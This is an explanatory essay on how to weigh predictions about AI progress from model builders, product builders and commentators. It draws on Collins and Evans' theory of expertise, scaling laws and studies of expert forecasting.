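# Model builders, product builders and commentators as judges of AI progress

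## Who trains models, who builds products and who comments

Public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) come from people with different jobs. Some train AI models, the large programs behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until they fit a mass of examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. Other people use finished models to build products, such as an assistant that answers an airline's customers. A third group writes and speaks about where the technology is heading. People in these groups often contradict one another, and most readers cannot check the technical work, so they consider who is speaking instead.

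A *model builder* designs, trains or fine-tunes AI models, especially large general-purpose ones. A *product builder* makes applications on top of models that others have trained. One example is Matt Shumer, whose essay on AI's coming effects reached a huge readership in February 2026. A *commentator* publicly judges AI progress without training models or building products as their main work. An *insider*, who may belong to any of these groups, is someone who works in any job at a company that trains leading models and who has access to unpublished results.

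### From the training run to the public argument

OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025. The company keeps much of its method secret, but the general sequence of steps is public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes that sequence in a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

To build a model, developers and hired data workers first collect text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material, and label some of the data by hand. A data worker handles many individual examples and may never see the model trained on them.

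Pretraining comes next. The developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, after its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The researchers and engineers running the training can see whether the error keeps falling and compare it with what they expected from smaller trial runs. They also see a lot of work that never becomes a product. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview, that exploratory research uses more of the company's computing power than training the finished model. Chen was describing his own company, but Epoch AI's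 *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* refers to an outside estimate for 2024 that is consistent with his account.

Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training adapts to particular uses. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, judging them by human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so they learn which weaknesses they can fix in a few weeks.

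Much of the testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models. One benchmark, GPQA, consists of graduate-level science questions, and leading models were already scoring above 80% on it in 2025. Company staff run most tests before release, and outside evaluators sometimes get early access. High scores can mislead because the questions may have been in a model's training data. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do worse in real conditions than their test results suggest.

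A released model becomes part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. OpenAI also offers its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Customers usually pay by use. This trade is now large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from more than 950 a year earlier.

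The developers of an airline's assistant might use a model through an API. They write the instructions, connect the model to booking records, add filters and decide when a human takes over. They cannot inspect a closed model's weights or training data, but they see how it handles angry passengers and badly worded requests, and how much changes when they switch to a newer model. This evidence is good, but it comes from one industry and one set of customers, while the company that trained the model can gather feedback from many more industries and customers.

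Commentators mostly encounter AI systems after release. They can use the products, read papers and benchmark tables, and talk to people inside the companies. They can become fluent in the field's language, which the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, but the companies decide how much to publish. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its survey of AI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size, data volume or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders know even less about systems that the companies use only internally.

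### People who fit none of the three groups

Academic researchers can train models, but rarely the leading ones. Stanford HAI credits industry with over 90% of the notable models of 2025. A university group may understand the mathematics of training as well as anyone at OpenAI and still not see what happens at the largest scale.

Independent evaluators test models they did not make. METR, an American non-profit, measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. Their staff can be as technical as a laboratory's, but they see how a model behaves in tests without having seen how it was made. Professional forecasters are skilled at putting probabilities on events and revising them as evidence arrives. Some are superforecasters, selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The Forecasting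 Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, helped Bengio and colleagues prepare their forecasts of AI capabilities.

Executives are insiders, but they usually don't build models. A profile from MIT Technology Review, which the site OODA Loop excerpted as *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI's research*, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "is not the one building the technology". He can ask the people who build it, which gives his judgment some value. Investors may see accounts and product plans that the public does not, and they have a financial stake in AI progress.

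### The "AI engineer"

Product builders acquired the name "AI engineers" in 2023. In *The Rise of the AI Engineer*, a June essay in Latent Space, the developer and podcaster swyx (Shawn Wang) predicted that software engineering would develop a new specialism in applying AI. He wrote that tasks that had needed a research team and five years in 2013 now needed the API's documentation and a free afternoon. He quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who expected AI engineers to outnumber the engineers who train models and added, "One can be quite successful in this role without ever training anything." The term was still new in October, and the programmer Simon Willison explained it in his closing talk at the first AI Engineer Summit, published as *Open questions for AI engineering* (2023).

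swyx was making a claim about knowledge as well as about jobs. The people who create models do not fully know what their models can do, he argued, and others find out by spending more time with them in fields that researchers neglect. His example was copywriting, where the company Jasper had built a business. In a footnote he granted that his model AI engineers probably could not explain on a whiteboard how a transformer works, the transformer being the neural-network design behind most current models. He drew a line on the other side too, between builders and those who only talk about AI, whether they warn of disaster or promise utopia. He was also recruiting: the essay doubled as the announcement of the summit, which he was organising. The argument may be right all the same, but it was product builders' own case for product builders.

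### How few people train the leading models

In 2023, the Latent Space essay gave a rough estimate of 5,000 researchers working on large language models worldwide, compared with 50 million software engineers. A current worldwide count is hard to find, but some figures are available for OpenAI. In December 2025, Chen spoke of about 500 people and some 300 projects, and agreed with his interviewer that those 500 were the core of the research team. Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart for The Information put the company's whole staff at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. If the research core had not grown since December, it was about a ninth of the company.

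IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. That figure does not separate out researchers. Epoch AI counts five laboratories at the frontier of computing power as of late 2025. If each had a research core the size of OpenAI's, the total would be 2,500 people. This estimate is rough, and some of the other four may well have more, but a few thousand is probably the right order of magnitude.

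Model builders also know one another. "Everyone kind of knows who they are," Chen said of the people the laboratories recruit, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies paying repeatedly to hire or keep the same small group. Agreement among a hundred model builders is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people who reached the same view separately.

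Working at a company such as OpenAI is weak evidence that someone has ever trained a model. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open roles in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of them at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. These figures cover only vacancies, and existing staff may be divided differently.

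### Why the borders are blurred

Those vacancies also show laboratories behaving like product companies. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* describes how, in the GPT-4 era, OpenAI's research side trained the models and a group called Applied used them to build ChatGPT and the API, with constant exchange between the two. In *Leadership updates* (2025), OpenAI described itself as a research company that also delivers products to hundreds of millions of people and improves its research through people's use of them. The current balance between research and products is disputed. In The Irish Times's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a person familiar with the company's research ambitions said that original research had become hard to pursue there. Chen replied that long-term, foundational research still takes most of OpenAI's computing power and investment.

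Model builders also use their own products heavily. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic also says its engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing that work. A model builder who predicts the future of programming may be drawing more on that daily experience than on anything learned from training models.

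Product builders also train models. The company behind Cursor, a programming tool first built on other companies' models, released its own coding model in 2025. Fine-tuning can take little data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. A firm that does this has, in a sense, trained a model, but it has learned little about pretraining a large one.

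Some commentators have technical backgrounds. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known critics of current AI methods, founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Willison builds software and writes one of the most widely read blogs on language models. Permanently assigning such people to one group does not work well, so it is more useful to ask what work a particular claim is based on and how recent that work is.

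### Four kinds of prediction

What the claim is about matters just as much. Suppose someone makes predictions about the airline's assistant. "A model will settle nine in ten complaints in a standard test without human help" is a capability prediction. "The first model to do so will arrive before the end of 2028" is a date prediction. People often combine the two, but a forecaster can be right about the ability and wrong by years about the timing. "Half of the large airlines will let such a model answer their customers" is a prediction about use, which depends on price, law and trust as well as on the model. "Call centres will employ a third fewer people" is an effect prediction. It could fail even if the other three came true, for example because cheaper service led more passengers to complain.

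In 2023 the product builder swyx noted that the job site Indeed listed ten times as many openings for machine-learning engineers as for AI engineers, and predicted that the ratio would invert within five years. This prediction about AI's effect on hiring can be checked in 2028.

Many capability predictions now refer to a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes at a 50% success rate, whereas Bengio and colleagues say that software agents of the same period could reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour. Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing also vary. Bengio and colleagues cite a doubling about every seven months, while METR's January estimate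 is a doubling every 89 days for the period since 2024.

A *probability forecast* attaches a number to an event, such as a 70% chance that a model will pass a given test by a given day. One outcome cannot prove the forecast right or wrong, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen about three times in ten. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If someone gives a hundred events a 70% chance each, about seventy should happen. Much of what people in all three groups publish about AI consists of predictions with neither a number nor a date, which cannot be checked.

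## Kinds of expertise about AI

Judging a claim by the work behind it requires some idea of what different kinds of work teach. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans proposed judging expertise by experience. They were writing about technical disputes that governments have to settle before the scientists agree, such as whether British beef is safe to eat. They wanted to avoid both deferring to anybody with a scientific qualification and treating every citizen's opinion on a technical question as equally informed.

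Someone with contributory expertise knows enough to add to a field's work. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss that work fluently with the people who do it, but may be unable to do it. Collins and Evans also described discrimination, the ability to judge experts from outside. Someone using it might ask whether a scientist has made unreliable claims before, or whether the present claim is suspiciously self-serving.

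Formal qualifications matter little in this scheme, so a particle physicist with opinions about AI counts as a member of the public. The scheme's best-known example comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved there, and had long kept sheep near a nuclear plant. Collins and Evans count this as contributory expertise, in some respects greater than that of the government's scientists. But the farmers did not know the scientists' technical language, and the scientists were reluctant to take their advice. A product builder who has run an airline's assistant for two years may be in a similar position when talking to laboratory staff.

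### Tacit knowledge and how people acquire it

Much of what specialists know is tacit, meaning they can use it but cannot put it into words. Riding a bicycle is the standard example, and Collins repeats it in an interview on the consultancy blog Anecdote. An engineer who has watched many training runs may likewise sense that one is going wrong before she can say why.

People acquire contributory expertise by doing the work among others who already do it. Collins and Evans point out that the scientists at the centre of a specialty often have the same formal qualifications as colleagues outside it. The scientists at the centre differ in belonging to the small group that has run the relevant experiments or worked with the relevant theories.

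Interactional expertise comes from talking with practitioners. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the idea partly to a 1990s argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who, according to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, spoke with complete fluency. Collins distinguished between groups and individuals. A language of tennis can exist only if some people play tennis, but an individual could learn it, and the understanding it carries, by talking to players. Collins and Evans conjecture that, in principle, no test using language alone could distinguish a practitioner from someone fully immersed in practitioners' talk, though they accept that this may be wrong.

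Reading is a poor substitute for such talk. In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans arranged kinds of knowledge in a "periodic table". Beer-mat knowledge is at the bottom, and the reviewer in Physics World's *spot the physicist* equates it with the knowledge needed for a pub quiz. Primary source knowledge, gained from a field's own papers, is higher up. But someone who learns from the papers may not know what matters to the field, according to a reader's notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009).

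In 1996 Joe Weber, a physicist whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves (faint ripples in space) had been controversial, published a paper linking the waves to bursts of gamma rays. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls asking people in the field what they thought of the paper and finding that nobody else had read it. To an outsider it looked like a candidate for a Nobel Prize, but the physicists ignored it because Weber had lost his credibility. Someone who follows AI only through published papers has the same difficulty telling which ones experts take seriously.

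Some ways of judging experts also demand more than others. Most people who follow the news know, without understanding any physics, that scientists have rejected cold fusion. The Cumbrian farmers made a more specific judgment, distrusting the nuclear plant's managers after years of dealing with them. Knowing to ignore Weber's paper took immersion in the field.

### The imitation games

Collins and Evans tested interactional expertise with a version of the parlour game behind Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge from a group questions two hidden people, one a member of that group and one pretending to be. In one pair of games, blind people pretended to be sighted before sighted judges, and sighted people pretended to be blind before blind judges. The blind pretenders did much better. They had spent their lives talking with sighted people, whereas few sighted people spend much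 time with blind people.

Collins had taken the test himself before those games. After nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists, he could discuss their subject but could not do the calculations or help build the apparatus. A physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered by email. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing one set was his. Seven could not tell which was his, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

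The test conditions favoured Collins. He and Evans note that the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. A working paper by Collins quotes the physicist Alan Sokal, who was struck by Collins's grasp of the physics but thought that such understanding was not enough for more ambitious sociological research.

In 2015, after several years of less contact with the field, Collins tried again with eight new questions and more participants. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The table gives average totals from three of the groups of markers.

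| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists new to the subject | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 | 11 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists worked alongside the specialists but scored only two points more than the social scientists. Markers who were new to the subject could barely tell anyone apart, which suggests that it may be hard to identify a real AI expert by how convincing the answers sound. The groups were tiny, and Collins organised the test, took it and reported it, so the large gaps are more believable than the small ones.

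When Collins marked the answers to a question about why a detector should go underground, he thought the physicists were all wrong. After many enquiries, he found that his own answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since changed their minds. He also roughly knew only 20 of the 45 physicists who emailed about a possible detection that September, when a few years before he would have known perhaps 40. Interactional expertise probably decays faster in AI than in gravitational-wave physics, because the leading AI models change several times a year.

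### Five people who are hard to classify

A laboratory's chief executive who no longer writes code is the case closest to Collins's fieldwork, because large physics projects also have managers. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) distinguish the technical know-how such managers bring from an earlier field from their experience of how scientists behave. The know-how transfers only if the manager has also become fluent in the new field. The experience helps because scientists often insist that rival approaches will fail and that their own is simple and ready to use, and an experienced manager knows when to discount these claims. A chief executive who used to train models may have both, while one who came from investing may have neither. Either can speak with authority about what the company will spend and release, since they help decide it. When they predict what a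 future model will be able to do, they are mostly passing on their staff's judgement, so the prediction's reliability depends on how well they can tell which staff to believe.

A pioneer of neural networks who has never trained a large language model has real contributory expertise, but in an earlier or neighbouring field. The astronomers' scores suggest that expertise in a neighbouring field helps little, and Collins and Evans cite a case in which outdated expertise did harm. The biologists Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis contributed to President Thabo Mbeki's decision to withhold anti-retroviral drugs from pregnant women in South Africa. I think the comparison only partly fits the pioneer, because today's models still learn by methods that earlier researchers developed.

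The pioneer's knowledge is therefore relevant to long-term questions, such as whether a method has a limit that more data will not remove. It is of little use for predicting how next year's models will score, unless the pioneer talks regularly with people who are training them.

Evaluators test models without training them, and Collins and colleagues admit that they have not settled how to classify such people. They write that peer reviewers are mainly interactional experts yet clearly contribute to the science. This is less of a problem for AI evaluators, because testing is a craft of its own. An evaluator at METR has contributory expertise in measurement and, with enough contact with developers, interactional expertise in training. That is the right background for predicting test results and for warning that a high score will not carry over to ordinary work. It is less useful for predicting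 whether developers can fix a particular fault by a given date.

Collins named science journalists among those who could gain interactional expertise, according to the news report *Faking it for physicists* (2006), but ten years of laboratory interviews may not be enough. Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. In the mid-1990s he began going to nearly all their conferences and talking physics over lunch and dinner, and he found himself joining in their technical conversations only towards the end of that decade. Interviews arranged by a press office involve much less contact. Collins and Evans suggest checking, among other things, how long the person has spent talking with the specialists and whether they know, without being told, which publications the specialists take seriously. A journalist who passes can say which approaches the laboratories expect to succeed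 and which public claims their staff privately doubt. This helps with predictions about what companies will do next, and somewhat with predictions about capabilities, but predictions about jobs need other knowledge.

The last case, which is newer than the scheme, is a researcher who chooses the questions and reads the results while AI agents write the code and run most of the experiments. She acquired her contributory expertise by writing code and running experiments herself, and she still uses it to notice when a result looks too good. But her work increasingly resembles a project manager's. The tacit part of her knowledge may fade as Collins's did, and a student who starts with agents may never acquire it. She is also gaining first-hand knowledge of what agents can and cannot do in research, which few other people have, so her predictions about automated research deserve attention when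 they concern work like her own.

Even a conventional researcher has first-hand experience of only a small part of the field. Collins argues in *Language and Practice* that most gravitational-wave physicists learned most of what they know about their field's practice through conversation, since each has worked on one narrow specialty. The same is probably true at a large AI laboratory. An engineer who keeps thousands of chips running may have learned about reinforcement learning by talking to people who work on it, much as a well-connected outsider would.

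### Who draws the boundary

Critics asked early on who gets to decide who the experts are. Some argued that nobody can identify the experts in a dispute until one side has won. Collins and Evans replied that governments cannot wait that long and already choose advisers, so it is better to choose them on stated grounds. They acknowledged that their own grounds rest on a preference, writing "this is the kind of society we like" about letting experienced specialists judge truth within a specialty.

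A reviewer of their book in American Scientist raised a more practical problem, arguing that the scheme makes sense when one specialty is plainly relevant but works less well when several compete. Forecasts about AI often involve competing specialties. People who train and test models can judge whether a model will settle nine in ten complaints, but judging whether call centres will then employ fewer people also involves economists, managers and regulators. Collins and colleagues later called the choice of relevant fields "technical formulation" and conceded that neither laypeople nor specialists reliably get it right. They would give the job to specialists together with social scientists who understand how expertise works, a group they call the Owls, but someone would still have to choose the group's members.

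Scholars also disagree about how much interactional expertise should count for. In *On interactional expertise*, Selinger and Mix (2004) objected that Collins had put activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on one level, which could make the category less valuable. The philosophers Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy wanted a looser definition, so that more outsiders could contribute to science. Collins and Evans replied with the example of the MMR vaccine scare, in which parents and journalists came to believe that the vaccine caused autism. In their view, the parents' enormous stake and vivid experience did not give them the knowledge to judge the medical evidence.

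Collins and Evans separate technical questions from political ones, in reply to the concern that this view protects specialists from criticism. Citizens need no expertise to say which risks they will accept, and politicians may overrule scientific advice as long as they do not misrepresent it. Outsiders can sometimes change the technical conclusion too. Collins and colleagues give the example of local people or employees who expose corrupt practice, which forces specialists to discard the affected data.

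Wider participation can also go wrong. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask on television, and its chairman invited viewers to conclude that the flasks were safe. Other experts noticed that the organisers had removed the wagon's wheels and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which could have made the crash worse if left in place. A company demonstrating a new AI model invites a similar judgement from viewers, who seldom know what the company left out.

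These replies work for physics, but AI is a harder case. Collins could attend the physicists' conferences and read their emails, but the leading AI companies decide which outsiders may talk to their staff and what those staff may disclose. The companies therefore partly control who can acquire interactional expertise about their work. An outsider's ignorance does weaken the outsider's predictions, but the company has helped to produce that ignorance.

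### Expertise and accurate prediction

Knowing which of these categories a person belongs to does not show how often their predictions come true. Collins and Evans stress that genuine experts in the same specialty disagree. If two people who train models give incompatible dates for the same achievement, at least one is wrong, but both are still contributory experts. The imitation games tested whether Collins could explain gravitational-wave physics as the physicists understood it, and nobody asked him to estimate the probability of a detection by a given year.

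A person can be good at building models without being good at making forecasts about them, and the reverse is also true. Whether the first skill improves the second needs separate evidence. When judging an AI researcher's expertise, it therefore helps to know which part of the work they have done, how recently, and how much they talk with people who do the rest. Only their past forecasts can show whether they forecast well.

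## The argument from hands-on experience

Many people trust model builders' predictions because model builders do the work. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People who train models know things about what makes a model capable that other people do not.
2. Some of this knowledge comes only from doing the work.
3. It makes their predictions about later systems more accurate.
4. Nothing else about model builders, such as a financial interest in AI's success, cancels the gain.

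If all four premises hold, a model builder's prediction deserves more weight than an equally confident prediction from someone else. But each premise can fail on its own. Premise 3, for example, would fail if skill at building models did not carry over to forecasting. Premise 2 affects how long any advantage lasts, since a careful commentator can read whatever model builders write down.

### Predicting a large training run from small ones

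The best evidence that model builders can predict later systems comes from scaling laws. While training a language model, developers track its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers spend more compute (more calculations) on training, and a scaling law is an equation for that curve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this one:

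L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss and C is the compute. Developers find a, b and c by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute they used.

Suppose a company trains three small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and they finish with losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. (These numbers are made up because OpenAI did not publish its fitted values.) The first tenfold increase cut the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 80% as much. If the law holds, each further tenfold increase will cut the loss by 80% as much as the one before. The cuts can then never total more than 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 2.00, so the loss cannot fall below 3.50 − 2.00 = 1.50. With compute measured in multiples of the smallest run, a is 2.00,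 c is 1.50 and b is about −0.097, because 10^−0.097 is about 0.8.

The company now plans a run with 10,000 times the compute of its largest trial, or a million times that of its smallest. A million is six tenfold increases, so the predicted loss is 2.00 × 0.8^6 + 1.50, or about 2.02.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss this way, measuring it on the company's own code, which had been kept out of the training data. Its staff fitted the curve to models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of the run's early results, and it was very accurate. OpenAI was reporting its own success, but other researchers have found similar laws for many kinds of model, so there is little reason to doubt the basic pattern.

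This supports premises 1 and 3 well, because OpenAI's staff could make a precise prediction about a model that did not yet exist. It supports premise 2 less. Anyone with a calculator could make the forecast in the example once they had the three losses, so part of OpenAI's advantage was simply having the measurements.

### The skill behind the small runs

Getting trustworthy measurements does take skill. Suppose somebody had chosen slightly poor settings for the third small model, and it had finished at 2.80 instead of 2.78. The prediction for the large run would then be 2.18 instead of 2.02, so an error of 0.02 in the measurement would cause an error of 0.16 in the prediction.

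Such errors are easy to make. Before training a model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far the algorithm moves the weights at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how many combinations of settings researchers must try before small models reveal a scaling law. They fitted the law to models with between 4 million and 34 million weights, tiny by current standards. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could see no law. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Smaller models were more sensitive to the settings, with 7.9% of combinations coming close to the best achievable loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

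A researcher who tried 16 combinations could reasonably have concluded that scaling laws do not exist at this size, and according to Lourie and colleagues, many researchers decided that small models were unreliable. Knowing how many combinations to try is the kind of thing people learn by training models. But the finding is now public, and the smallest of these models trains in under an hour on a single chip. A laboratory's private know-how can become public within a few years, so model builders' advantage lies mostly in what they have learned recently.

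People with hands-on experience have also been wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, concluded that developers with more compute should enlarge their models much faster than their training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. By then several companies had trained large models on too little data. Researchers later traced the disagreement to details such as how each team counted a model's weights and tuned its settings. Both teams had plenty of contributory expertise, so someone who deferred to model builders in 2021 would have accepted a mistaken conclusion, although other model builders later corrected it.

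*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) more directly tested the skill of choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave them eight problems in AI research. Each participant decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI model wrote the code. At least two people attempted each problem, with 40 hours on one specialised chip, and the best attempt at each became the standard. Twenty AI models then did the same work. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

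This result counts against a strict reading of premise 2, because an AI model has never had a research career. Without spending years choosing experiments, a system can apparently acquire enough of what people learn that way to do better on these problems. However, the problems suited the models because every attempt received a clear score, usually within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

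The transcripts also show how experience helps. In the strongest human attempts, researchers began by measuring how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated a run. A person who has been fooled by a lucky result learns to check for one, and the same habit should help in judging a rival's announcement. The study cannot show how much the researchers' experience helped, since nobody without it took part.

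### From loss to ability

Few people outside a laboratory care about loss. An airline cannot tell from a predicted loss of 2.02 whether the model will be able to settle a complaint.

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to an ability, GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of problems in writing short Python programs, by extrapolating from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It showed very accurate predictions for one group and described the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The method works only if the smaller models can solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't predict abilities that small models lack completely, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

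The same report says that some abilities "remain hard to predict", and gives the example of a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all the worked examples shown to the model are good bets that won or bad bets that lost, so it may learn to judge a bet by its outcome. Larger models did worse on this task than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to do worse.

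Such cases are common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes in the test could also change the trend. Scores on a set of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but an erratic one in another's, which used fewer answer choices.

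Other researchers are more optimistic. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted directly from training compute. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a predictor trained on the performance of earlier models had an average error of 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. Forecasting scores on familiar tests is evidently getting easier. But the predictor was trained only on data from openly published models, so this progress reduces the advantage of working at a leading laboratory.

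Premise 3 is therefore strongest for loss and weaker for scores on existing tests. Scaling laws give it little support for abilities that nobody has yet seen in any model.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Where no formula applies, a model builder has to rely on judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition. Kahneman had mostly studied errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the signs an expert observes to be reliably linked to outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, but people making long-range political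 forecasts do not. They added that confidence is a poor guide to skill, because unskilled people can feel just as sure.

A *training run next month* meets the conditions fairly well. Loss follows a regular curve, and an engineer who runs small experiments may see hundreds of results a year, many within hours. The effects of individual changes to a model are harder to predict than the curve, but they still follow patterns. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI models could predict the effects of 269 proposed changes across eight machine-learning tasks. The best model got the direction right 82% of the time and explained about half of the variation in results, though it underestimated large effects. An experienced engineer could therefore learn these patterns, though the study doesn't show how well people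 have learned them. But even a senior researcher has seen only a few full-scale runs, because they are so expensive.

A *benchmark score next year* only partly meets the conditions. Forecasters get feedback, because there are many benchmarks and results arrive every few months. But next year's score depends on training methods nobody has tried yet and on how hard companies work on that test. Regularities can also change without warning. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of leading models at choosing experiments had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. Over nine months, the old rate would multiply efficiency by about 1.6 and the new one by 8, so years of experience with the old trend would have made a forecaster too cautious.

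A company's staff may also predict their own benchmark scores well because they can influence them. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who was sure he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, a company that expects to lead on a benchmark can assign people and compute to that benchmark until it leads. Its prediction may come true, but that reflects its plans more than its insight into AI, and readers can infer little from it about benchmarks the company doesn't intend to work on.

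The prediction *general AI in ten years* fails both conditions. General AI has never arrived, so nobody has learned which signs come before it. A researcher who made the prediction in 2023 will wait years to find out whether it was right, and even then may be arguing about whether a particular system counts. A researcher can therefore train models for two decades without getting any practice at this kind of prediction.

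### Guessing which research idea will work

Choosing between research ideas is part of a model builder's daily work, so it ought to be a favourable test of premise 3. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. They removed the results and asked which idea had performed better on more benchmarks.

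The human part of the study involved 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five were assigned to each of five topics, and 68% had published on their topic. The researchers judged 45 pairs in total, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, about what tossing a coin would give.

Wen and colleagues also report that the best researchers, one from each topic, scored 60% overall. However, they identified those researchers from the same results, and picking the best of five coin-tossers in each topic would give nearly 70% on average. Individual researchers agreed with the majority of their group 75.1% of the time, not much more than the 69% or so expected from five people tossing coins. The experts were not united behind a wrong theory, and seem mostly to have been guessing.

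The study's own AI system was right on 29 pairs, or 64.4%. It combined a search of earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on 6,000 past pairs. It scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 test pairs, so the pairs given to people were probably harder than average. The system was also marked more strictly than the researchers, because its answers counted only if they stayed the same when the two ideas were swapped.

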